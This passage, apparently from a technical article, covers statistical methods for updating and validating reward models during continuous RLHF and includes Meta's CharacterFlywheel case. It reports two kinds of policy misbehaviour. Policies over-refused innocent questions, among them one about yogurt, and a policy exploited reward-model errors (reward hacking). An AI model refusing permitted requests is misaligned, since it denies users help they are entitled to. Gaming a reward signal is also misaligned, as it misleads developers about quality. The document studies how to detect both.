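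One-pass updating needs discounting too if standards change. As H grows, the steps become smaller, and new labels change the model less. Multiplying H by 0.99 before adding each group would keep the model responsive, but Li and colleagues' guarantees wouldn't cover this because they assume the true weights never change.

Discounting by age also reduces the weight of old labels that are still correct, including those that trained the model not to reward repeated questions. A developer can keep a small set of these labels at full weight.

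### Why scores from different versions don't match

Suppose a reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0, and after an update scores them at 0.7 and −0.3. Both versions predict that A will win 73% of the time, but a rule that accepts only scores above 1.5 would accept A before the update and reject it afterwards. The same problem would affect Han and colleagues' suggestion to count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, and an alarm that goes off when the average score falls below a fixed level.

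*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) fixes the zero point of the reward scores by requiring them to average 0 over a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed policy's responses. This makes overall averages comparable across updates, but not the scores on individual prompts, which can still shift in opposite directions.

A rule for individual responses needs to compare each response's score with that of a reference response to the same prompt. If an update lowers response A's score from 2.0 to 0.7 and the reference's from 0.5 to −0.8, A's lead is still 1.5. Updates can also widen the gaps between scores. A lead of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 to 95%, so if the reward model becomes more confident, more responses will pass the same threshold. After each update, the developer should check the predicted win rates against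 fresh labels and adjust the threshold if necessary.

Changes between reward model versions can also disturb policy training. PPO compares each score with an estimate of the policy's usual score. If an update adds 1 to every score, all responses look better than usual until the estimate adjusts, and the policy learns to repeat bad responses along with good ones. The DeepMind procedure avoids this because it uses the predicted probability that one response beats another, which stays the same when both scores rise by the same amount.

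Stored scores become outdated in the same way. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a traffic-control system that learns from a language model's preferences and reuses past experience. After every update to the reward model, the system rescores all stored experience so that the policy never trains on a mix of old and new scores.

### Starting from an existing dataset

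A new scoring layer starts with random weights, so its first scores are useless for training a policy. Developers can train the layer on an existing set of comparisons before online collection. The traffic-control system had no such set, so its developers trained an agent on an arbitrary substitute reward and then collected preferences on the agent's behaviour.

An existing dataset can slow later learning. If a developer starts with 40,000 old comparisons and adds 100 groups of new ones, the new labels make up only 14% of the total. Counting each old label a tenth as much raises the new labels' share of the weight to 62%.

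Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, offer a principled way to choose how much weight to give old comparisons. They turn the comparisons into a prior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and update it as new feedback arrives. The prior allows for raters who choose carelessly and raters who have a different idea of what is good. More labels average out only the errors from carelessness.

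Suppose the value that old raters place on a citation typically differs from the value current users place on it by 0.5 points of score. Even a million old labels measure only the old raters' view, so the uncertainty about current users can't fall much below 0.5. If current users compare evenly matched responses that differ by one citation, 16 comparisons reduce the standard error to 0.5. Those 16 labels should therefore get about as much weight as the entire old dataset when estimating how much current users value a citation.

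Agnihotri and colleagues report that their algorithm substantially outperformed the alternatives they tested. However, its online phase uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and the theory covers choices from a fixed list of options. Their reasoning about the old raters still applies to a language reward model, but the developer would have to estimate how much the old and new raters differ. One way is to have current raters relabel some of the old comparisons.

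Old data stay useful longest for cases that new comparisons rarely cover, such as obvious mistakes that the policy no longer makes. If the reward model continues training on new labels alone, it can forget how to score these cases, so the replayed sample should include some of the original dataset.

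## Measuring uncertainty when each question depends on earlier answers

Each update to the reward model affects later labels, because the policy then generates different responses and the selection rule picks different pairs. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the developer chose the questions and the number of labels in advance, fitted the right model, looked at the results once, and collected labels that are independent of each other. Continuous collection can violate all of these assumptions, and each violation requires a separate correction.

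### When answers decide what to ask next

Suppose the policy starts putting a summary at the top of its replies, and raters prefer such replies exactly half the time. The developer collects 10 comparisons between the new style and the old. Under the selection rule, the developer moves on to something else if the new style wins fewer than five, and otherwise collects 90 more comparisons.

Over many such trials, the observed win rate averages 44%, although the true rate is 50% and annotators label honestly. The rule stops collection early in 38% of trials, and the observed win rate in those averages 34%. In the other 62%, it averages 51%. The overall average is too low because an unlucky start can end collection before later labels offset it, whereas collection continues after a lucky start and later labels dilute its effect.

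One useful fact survives. Let y be 1 if the new style wins a comparison and 0 if it loses, and let p be the true probability of a win. The error y − p averages zero given everything that happened before, however the developer chose the question. Mathematicians call a running total of such errors a martingale, and they can limit how far it strays. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n errors is no larger than

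√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary 95% interval when the win rate is near 50%.

For a single style, the number of labels also depends on the answers, so the bound has to hold at every stage where collection could stop. The example has two such stages, and the developer can split the 5% chance of error between them. The interval is then ±47 percentage points after 10 labels and ±15 after 100, compared with ±31 and ±10 for ordinary intervals. The estimate is still biased, but the interval is wide enough to account for the bias.

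The same reasoning extends to all the weights of a reward model with linear scores, and the guarantee for one-pass updating is a bound of this kind. Such bounds hold for any rule for selecting questions, but their width grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. With 4,096 features, the bound multiplies the standard error by about 64, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval.

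### Exploring first and exploiting later

A developer who controls the selection rule can get much narrower intervals. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme for comparing a fixed set of items, such as several language models. An item's score on a prompt is a weighted sum of the prompt's features, with separate weights for each item.

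In round t of the first stage, the algorithm compares a random pair with probability 1/t^α. Otherwise, it compares the item with the highest estimated score for that prompt with a random opponent. After a set number of rounds, it makes only the second kind of comparison. With α = 1/4, the chance of a random pair is 50% in round 16 and 27% in round 200, so about 70 of the first 200 comparisons use random pairs.

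Lu and colleagues prove three things about this scheme, leaving out logarithms:

- The estimation error shrinks at least as fast as t^(α − 1/2) in the first stage and t^(−1/2) in the second. With α = 1/4, halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds in the first stage but only 4 times as many in the second.
- The average regret from not always picking the best item shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds.
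- After a correction for bias, the estimated weights approach a normal distribution whose spread the developer can calculate from the data. Ordinary-looking 95% intervals therefore become valid as labels accumulate, even though earlier answers influenced the questions.

Always picking the apparent best item still gives information about the others, partly because the opponent is random. The proof also assumes that every item is the best choice for a reasonable share of prompts, so the pick varies with the prompt. An old policy that a newer one beats on every kind of prompt would violate this assumption. The proof also requires the mix of prompts to stay the same throughout.

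In simulations, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true weight approached 95% as the data grew. A version without exploration estimated weights and chose items poorly. One that never stopped exploring had the most accurate estimates but higher regret. The test on real models used five models, 100 anatomy questions and GPT-4 as the judge, so it provides no evidence about human raters.

The theory also requires a far longer first stage than the experiments used. For five models with α = 1/4 and one comparison per round, it requires on the order of 5¹², or about 240 million, rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first stage in the test with real models lasted 3,000 rounds.

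### When preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry

Lu and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose that response A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A and C tie. This could happen if raters notice different qualities in different pairs. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce all three results, because the first two imply odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A over C, which is a 69% win rate.

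Training finds a compromise, and the compromise depends on how often raters saw each pair:

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Predicted: A over B, and B over C | Predicted: A over C |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 53% | 57% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 57% | 64% |
| 50%, 50%, almost none | 60% | 69% |
| True preferences | 60% | 50% |

With equal sampling, the scores of A, B and C are 0.134, 0 and −0.134. If the selection rule almost never pairs A with C, the scores become 0.405, 0 and −0.405, even though the raters' preferences are the same. The second set of scores predicts that raters prefer A to C 69% of the time. A million more labels would only make that estimate more precise. A larger network wouldn't help either, because any model that gives each response a single score has the same restriction.

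The developer can at least choose which compromise to estimate. The Chatbot Arena platform did this with live human votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). It showed some pairs of models more often than others to reduce uncertainty faster, then divided each vote's loss by the probability of showing that pair, so that the scores estimate what equal sampling would have given. In the second row of the table, this method gives each A–C label a weight of 10 and every other label a weight of 2.2, which brings the predicted probability that A is preferred to C back from 64% to 57%.

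Weighting adds noise because a few labels get large weights. In this example, 10,000 weighted labels are worth roughly 6,200 equally weighted ones. If only 1% of comparisons were between A and C, the same 10,000 labels would be worth fewer than 900.

Chiang and colleagues also used "sandwich" standard errors, which estimate the noise from how far the votes were from the predictions instead of relying on the Bradley–Terry formula. In large samples, these give valid intervals for the best-fitting scores even if the model is wrong, but they don't correct its predictions. The interval for A over C would settle around 57%, while the true rate is 50%. A developer who cares about that pair should use its raw win rate.

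### When a wrong model also chooses the questions

A wrong model does more damage when it is also used to choose the questions. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, study algorithms that receive a context, choose an action, observe the outcome and adjust later choices. In reward modeling, the context would be a prompt, the action the pair of responses chosen for comparison, and the outcome a preference label.

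In the example, the context is either −4 or 1, with equal probability. The better of two actions has an average outcome of 1/2 in both contexts, and the worse one has 1/12. The algorithm wrongly assumes that each action's outcome is a slope multiplied by the context.

If the algorithm happens to use the better action mostly in context 1 early on, it estimates a slope near 0.5. It then predicts an outcome near −2 in context −4 and avoids the action there, so it collects little data that could correct the prediction. If it starts by using the better action mostly in context −4, it estimates a slope near −0.125, predicts a negative outcome in context 1 and avoids the action there, so this mistake also persists.

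Guo and Xu ran this simulation 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each, giving every action at least a 1% chance of selection. The unweighted estimates clustered around two different values. Weighting by the inverse of the selection probabilities removed this bias, but the selection probabilities still differed from run to run, and so did the amount of noise. As a result, the weighted estimates didn't follow a normal distribution, and ordinary intervals would still have been unreliable.

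Weighted estimates provably become approximately normal if the selection probabilities stabilize as data accumulate. It helps to give every action a minimum probability, which can shrink over time if it shrinks more slowly than 1/t. It also helps to use a smooth selection rule, whose probabilities shift gradually as scores change. A rule that always takes the top-scoring option can switch its choice completely after a tiny change in scores.

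The DeepMind selection rule has neither feature. For each prompt, it always picks the most uncertain of 120 pairs. The other 119 have no chance of selection, and weighting can't make up for their absence. If the developer instead picks a random pair a fifth of the time, every pair has at least a 1 in 600 chance, so weighting becomes possible. But for estimates about typical pairs, 10,000 weighted labels would be only about as informative as 2,000 random ones, so the developer could simply analyse the random fifth.

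Choosing pairs more evenly preserves more information, but the developer gives up some of the benefit of active selection. If half the pairs are three times as likely to be chosen as the other half, 10,000 labels give about as much information as 7,500 random ones. Weights are most useful for measurement, and a developer can still train the reward model on the selected labels without them.

### Looking at the results repeatedly

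When labels arrive continuously, developers may check the results every day, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the developer tests for a difference after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 labels, each time at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It would be 23% if each test used separate data, but it is lower because each test includes the labels from the previous ones. With 20 evenly spaced tests, the chance is about 25%. An automatic trigger that updates the reward model when quality seems to fall also counts as a test each time it runs.

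The problem grows with the number of models. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. The same methods produced one in under 4% of runs when the ranking was checked only once, at a planned point.

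A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however often the developer checks the results. The developer can build one by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler. To test whether a new policy beats the old one in more than half of comparisons, the gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes 20% of current wealth on the new policy in each comparison. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a loss by 0.8.

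If the new policy wins half the time or less, the game is fair or unfavourable. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The developer can check after every label and stop as soon as it does. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the wealth is

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ = 7.5

At the same win rate, it reaches 20 after about 150 labels, while an ordinary one-sided test that checks the data only once, at a planned point, would need about 70.

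The best stake depends on the unknown win rate. A stake of 20% suits a policy that wins 60% of the time, but it would lose money in the long run if the win rate were 52%. Khosravi and Huo therefore average the wealth of five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. In the simulation with six equal models, their method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

To get an interval instead of a test, the developer runs such bets against every possible win rate and rules out the values against which a gambler has become rich. Averaging over a continuous range of stakes leads to a standard formula for the half-width after n labels:

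w(n) = (1/n) √[(n/4 + ρ) ln(400(n/4 + ρ)/ρ)]

The 400 is 1/0.05², and ρ sets the sample size at which the interval is most efficient. With ρ = 315, which suits about 10,000 labels, the intervals compare as follows:

| Labels | One planned look | Valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.5 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 points | ±0.5 points |

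Because these intervals hold at every sample size, they also hold when the decision to stop depends on earlier answers. If the policy changes during collection, however, they cover its average win rate so far, not its current one. For example, if a policy wins 50% of its first 5,000 comparisons and then improves to 60% for the next 5,000, the interval covers the average of 55%.

Khosravi and Huo's method requires all models to answer the same test items, so it doesn't apply to votes between pairs of models. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) covers that case and allows both adaptive choice of pairs and continuous monitoring. LMArena, which runs the public ranking Chatbot Arena, publishes confidence intervals with its scores. Intervals designed for one look would be too narrow for a reader who checks every day and waits for a new leader.

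### Many labels from the same people

So far, the calculations have treated labels as if each came from a different person. Suppose 100 raters each supply 100 labels, and the developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer response. Some raters like detail and others don't, so two labels from one rater resemble each other more than two labels from different raters. If this within-rater correlation is r and each rater supplies m labels, the variance of the average is larger than for independent labels by a factor of

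1 + (m − 1)r

Even a small correlation between labels from the same rater can greatly increase the uncertainty. With an average of 50%, a correlation of 0.05 means that the raters' personal rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If each rater gives 100 labels, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so 10,000 labels carry the information of about 1,700 independent ones. The standard error is then 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.5.

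| Raters | Labels each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 100 people adds almost no information here, while spreading the original 10,000 labels over 1,000 people makes them four times as informative. Datasets differ greatly in how many conversations each person contributes. Chiang and colleagues count 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's dataset, and 243,329 from 90,051 people in Chatbot Arena's. If labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the Anthropic data would be as informative as fewer than 3,000 independent labels for this kind of question.

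The correlation between labels from the same rater depends on what the developer measures. For example, a rater who tends to click on the left has little effect on a policy's win rate if the system assigns sides at random. The developer should therefore estimate the correlation's effect on uncertainty separately for each result. A simple way is to repeatedly draw raters at random with replacement, include all of a rater's labels each time that rater is drawn, and recalculate the result. The spread of the recalculated results shows the uncertainty, including the part due to the choice of raters.

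Confidence intervals can leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters if they are computed by resampling something else. *Video2World* (2026), which tests coding agents that build interactive simulations from videos, collected 243 usable judgements from 12 people, three for each of 81 comparisons. It computes confidence intervals by resampling the videos and states that they apply to that group of raters. All three raters agreed on the direction of preference in only 31 of the 81 comparisons, so a different group might have produced a noticeably different ranking. With only 12 people, resampling the raters would give at best a rough estimate of this uncertainty.

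When feedback is collected continuously, raters' answers also affect the questions other raters see. If the morning shift likes long answers, the policy may write longer ones by the afternoon. Resampling raters doesn't capture this effect, because it can't show what the policy would have written after a different morning shift. Assigning raters to shifts at random helps separate differences between raters from changes in the policy over time.

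### What to randomise and record

Most of these corrections are impossible without information that exists only at the moment of collection. A selection probability depends on the reward model and the candidate responses at that time, and both soon change. Besides the dates and versions needed to detect drift, the developer should store:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The probability of choosing this prompt, this pair and this rater | Reweighting the labels to represent a different mix |
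| All the candidate responses, including those not shown | Checking the probabilities and testing other selection rules |
| A pseudonym for the rater | Resampling by rater |
| Which response was on which side | Detecting raters who favour one side |
| Requests that raters skipped or never answered | Finding out which comparisons are missing |
| Every look at the results, and the rule for stopping | Correcting for repeated looks |

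Recording assignment probabilities is useful only if prompts were assigned to raters with some randomness. If specialists judge every medical prompt and general raters judge everything else, nobody can tell whether medical labels differ because of the topic or because of the raters. Sending a random tenth of each group's prompts to the other group would separate these effects. If the aim is to represent both groups equally, a medical label from a general rater would then get a weight of 10, and one from a specialist a weight of about 1.1.

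The developer can't use the logs to fully correct for comparisons that raters choose to skip. The developer knows the probability of asking for each comparison, but has to estimate the probability that the rater will answer, as with reactions that users choose to give.

Outsiders can also check results more easily when they know how the method has changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the company publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and has logged all changes to its leaderboard method since July 2025.

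### Where linear theory stops

Most of the theory above assumes roughly the setting of one-pass updating, where the features are fixed and only the last layer is trained. Lu and colleagues leave nonlinear models to future work. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) derives intervals for scores that vary with the prompt, but assumes that the number of models and features stays fixed while the number of comparisons grows without limit. A reward model with 4,096 features and 10,000 labels is far from that situation, even if only its last layer is trained.

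Training the whole network causes a more basic difficulty. Guo and Xu's theory allows the working model to be wrong, but it still requires the quantity of interest to have one well-defined value. A large network can make the same predictions with many parameter settings, so a confidence interval for one parameter has little meaning. Intervals for differences between scores make more sense. According to Liu and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) provides guarantees for such differences in some problems where the training loss is nonconvex. But they describe valid inference when data are collected adaptively and raters differ as "largely open".

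The theory of policy training has similar limits. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write that complete and precise results exist only for relatively basic settings. Their book deals mainly with problems that have a finite number of situations and actions, while in a conversation both are practically unlimited.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by holding the trained reward model fixed and measuring how often it agrees with fresh labels on randomly chosen pairs. The agreement rate is an average of right and wrong predictions, so its confidence interval doesn't depend on how the network computes scores. With 70% agreement on 2,000 comparisons, 10 from each of 200 raters, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points if the within-rater correlation of correct predictions is 0.05. The agreement rate describes the model's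 average accuracy on that mix of prompts and raters, but it doesn't provide a confidence interval for the score of any particular response.

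## Testing whether each new reward model is better

A high agreement rate means that a reward model predicts raters' choices well, but it doesn't guarantee a better policy. In PPO experiments for *RewardBench 2*, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. So developers also have to test the resulting policies, eventually with users. The best-documented production case is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026.

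### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. In each cycle, Meta sampled conversations with the latest version from users and internal testing. Hired annotators compared possible replies. In static comparisons, they judged the last reply in a recorded conversation. In interactive ones, they chatted with the character themselves and chose between two replies at every turn. Reward models trained on the accumulated comparisons then guided the training of the next version.

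After the launch, Meta tested each new version in a randomised live trial, or A/B test. For seven days, typically 10% of traffic went to the new version and 10% to the current one. Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is roughly the average share of days on which a person used the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it.

Depth alone can be misleading. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each and another 100 send 5 each, for an average of 27.5. If a new version drives away half of the light users, the average rises to 35, although the total falls from 5,500 messages to 5,250. The drop in breadth would reveal the problem.

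The table shows the change in engagement for each public version. It also shows how often Meta's main reward model rated the new version's response above the previous version's, on prompts from users and from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, user prompts | Reward model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
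| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions increased both measures, but the table shows only six that clearly did. The seventh, version 8, increased depth, but its breadth fell slightly, within the margin of error. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both by more than chance would easily explain.

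Engagement is Meta's goal for the product. A rise means that people used the chatbot more, not that it did them any good.

Some of the gains also come from changes other than better reward models. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, about equal to that version's total gain. Version 10 began adding images without being asked, which Meta describes as the main cause of that version's improvement. Meta also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm during the project, and this raised breadth by 1.52% in a separate test.

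Meta's experience suggests a sequence of checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Score each new batch of comparisons before training on it.
2. Test the retrained reward model on a frozen set of comparisons and on a rolling set of recent ones.
3. Train a trial policy, and score its responses with a second reward model built from different data.
4. Run a randomised live test.

### Testing on a batch before training on it

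Meta kept the reward models from four successive stages and tested each on every batch. The table shows accuracy on each new batch for the reward model trained only on earlier batches and for the one also trained on the new batch.

| New batch | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
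| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The "after" figures show a large improvement from each update, but these gains don't always carry over to the next month's conversations. The October update raised accuracy on October's static comparisons by 15 points. On November's static comparisons, which neither model had been trained on, the September model scored 55.8% and the October model 55.7%. The November update was more useful, raising accuracy on December's static comparisons from 55.5% to 61.9%.

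Researchers who study data streams call this method prequential evaluation, or test-then-train. Each example first tests the model and then trains it. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, show that averaging the errors over the whole stream gives a pessimistic result, because the average still includes mistakes the model made when it was barely trained. If a reward model is right 55% of the time in its first ten batches and 65% in the next ten, the overall average is 60%, although its current accuracy is 65%.

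They recommend averaging over a window of recent examples or giving older errors less weight, which also reveals sudden changes sooner. In their simulations, an alarm based on the whole history missed the change in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, it took about 19,700 examples to detect the change, compared with about 840 when older errors counted less. These were simple classification tasks, but the arithmetic applies to any stream.

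A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, so Gama and colleagues suggest tracking a short and a long window together and watching for a gap between them.

The developer should use only the randomly chosen pairs for this test, because even a good model will do badly on pairs selected for their uncertainty. Batches vary in difficulty, so the developer should compare the old and new reward models on the same batch.

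The method is also always one batch behind. By the time the developer has tested the November reward model on the December comparisons, they are about to replace it with an untested model trained on December's data.

### Frozen and rolling test sets

To test a new reward model, the developer has to keep some comparisons out of training. If one set stays the same for months, the developer can use it to check whether the reward model has lost anything it learned earlier. Over four stages, the accuracy of Meta's reward model on a fixed set of comparisons from September fell from 72.5% to 71.5%, then rose to 73.2% and 74.2%, so new training caused no lasting loss. Meta credits this to keeping its annotation guidelines nearly constant.

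The quality of the labels in the test set matters. Meta had three annotators judge each comparison in a sample from user traffic, then trained reward models on three versions of the labels. It tested the models against one randomly chosen label per comparison, and also against only the comparisons on which all three annotators agreed.

| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
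|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per comparison | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training raised the reward model's accuracy by about 4 points when measured on unanimous labels, but seemed to make almost no difference when measured on single labels. Single labels were still as good as unanimous ones for training, because random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons. Meta cautions that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

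Single labels hide improvements in a reward model. As a simplified example, suppose each annotator matches the majority view 70% of the time, and a reward model improves from matching it 67% of the time to 71%. Measured against one annotator's labels, the reward model's accuracy rises only from 56.8% to 58.4%, because the annotator's errors hide more than half of the gain.

However, three such annotators would all agree on only 37% of comparisons, so a consensus set would need about eight labels for each usable comparison. In this example, using those labels on eight different comparisons would detect the improvement at least as reliably. The advantage of a consensus set is that its labels match the majority view about 93% of the time. When the reward model disagrees with one of them, the reward model is probably wrong, and it is useful for a person to examine the case.

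A consensus set leaves out comparisons that people disagree on, so it can't show whether the reward model serves people with unusual tastes. Like any fixed set, it also becomes outdated as the policy changes.

The remedy is a second test set that changes over time. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) describes this as a periodic holdout whose test examples the developer may update. For a reward model, the set might contain 2,000 recent comparisons, with new ones replacing the oldest 500 after every batch.

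Each update to the test set changes its difficulty. A reward model might score 70% on the old set and 66% on the updated one only because the new comparisons are harder. If its successor scores 68% on the updated set, it is 2 points better, but a chart of the published scores would show a decline from 70% to 68%. The developer therefore has to run the old reward model on the updated set as well.

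Testing on recent comparisons can still overstate a reward model's accuracy if its training data come from the same batch. Meta doesn't state whether it held out the comparisons behind the "after" figures. Even if it did, accuracy fell from 72% on October's comparisons to 56% on November's.

### When the win rate is too high

Meta also used its reward models to judge new versions of the policy. Before the launch, it could check these judgements against those of human annotators, who chatted with two versions at once and chose between their replies at every turn. Meta randomly picked which reply would continue the conversation, so that the history wouldn't favour either version.

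For versions 2 to 7, the annotators preferred the new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. By the reward model's scores, the new version won 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. The average margin above 50% was about five times as large for the reward model as for the annotators. Random errors in the annotators' choices explain some of this gap, because they pull the win rate towards 50%. Over-optimisation could explain the rest, since each version was trained to score highly on a reward model.

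The reward model preferred version 12 to version 11 in 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts, the highest rate of any public version, but in 43.7% on internal prompts. In the live test, depth dropped by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Meta concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic behind the reward model's training data and had moved into a region where the model's scores were unreliable.

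It is unclear exactly what the two win rates compare. The main text describes them as results on two sets of prompts, but a figure caption refers to separate reward models trained on internal and user traffic. Either way, Meta had two signals from different data that conflicted sharply before users' behaviour confirmed the problem.

The team then began aiming for a reward model win rate of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a warning. This rule doesn't fit Meta's own results very well. Versions 10, 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on one of the two measures, but all three increased engagement. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Its win rate reached 68.1% on user prompts, although Meta writes that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit.

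Version 12 stands out much more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for that version and at most 11 for any other. There was only one failure, so neither rule has been properly tested.

Other developers shouldn't copy the 65% figure, because a win rate depends on how much has changed between versions. If a developer releases a version every week and each one beats the last 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the newest version would beat the one from four weeks earlier about 69% of the time. A developer who released the same improvements once a month would therefore exceed 65% without having optimised any harder.

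### Adding a second reward model

A developer can check for this kind of divergence before release. They first train a trial policy with the new reward model, then use a second reward model, not used in that training, to compare the trial policy's responses with the current policy's. If the trial policy's win rate keeps rising under the new reward model but stalls or falls under the second, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the new one.

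Validation scores can't replace testing a reward model by training a policy against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that did better on validation tests when they reasoned before scoring. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, once policies trained against them.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an error that a second reward model exposed. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while one kept out of training gave them negative scores. The problem didn't appear on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was correct. Test prompts therefore have to include harmless ones to reveal this kind of error.

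The second model needs different data as well as a different design. Meta had two kinds of reward model, one that scored each response separately and one that took both responses as input. On user prompts, both rated version 12 much better, by 70.7% and 66.8%, so checking one against the other would not have revealed a problem.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limits of such comparisons. Suppose J reward models have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between them. If their scores have a common scale and zero point for each prompt, then

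variance of the average score's error = σ² [1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. For two models with σ = 1 and independent errors, both quantities are 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, disagreement falls to 0.1, but the error variance of the average rises to 0.9. The models agree more because they make the same mistakes.

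Comparing reward models with each other cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If two models overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores look the same as they would if long answers really were better. The developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the reward models, such as careful human judgements of the trial policy's highest-scoring responses or a program that checks the answers. These checks have errors too, so Afrin and Shihab recommend using two that work in different ways.

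Users' reactions have drawbacks as data for the second model. Meta tried five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only the models that predicted continuation and thumbs-up, and used them as extra scores when choosing responses for fine-tuning, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer later. The share of positive reactions also varied so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict reactions by recognising the activity instead of judging the response.

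These signals would probably have missed the problem with version 12 too. In a small study, Meta found that the two models it kept agreed closely with its main reward model and that their scores rose from version 7 to version 12.

A trial policy can turn out badly even if its reward model is good, so replacing the reward model won't always help. Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't affect the reward. The average number of emojis in a response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes this to the training prompts, which contained earlier messages full of emojis that the policy could imitate.

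### Running a live test

A live test of a whole new version can't isolate the effect of the reward model, because other things change too. A developer can isolate it by training two policies from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and settings, and changing only the reward model. Meta used this design to test other choices, including which prompts to train on. Training on prompts from the latest version's traffic gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from earlier versions. Meta doesn't report a live test that compares two reward models this way.

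Each user should see only one version throughout the test. Meta calculates its margins of error from each person's total, so a thousand messages from one user don't count as a thousand independent results. Even with many users, some tests were inconclusive. For example, version 8's change in depth could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.8% to +8.0%. The developer should fix the length of the test in advance or use margins of error that account for checking the results repeatedly.

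A live test also can't detect damage to abilities that users rarely need. Between versions 8 and 14, the model's score on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, while engagement rose. That may not matter for a character chatbot, but a general assistant would need separate tests of such skills. Serious harms that affect one conversation in a million are also unlikely to change an average, so before release Meta requires automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

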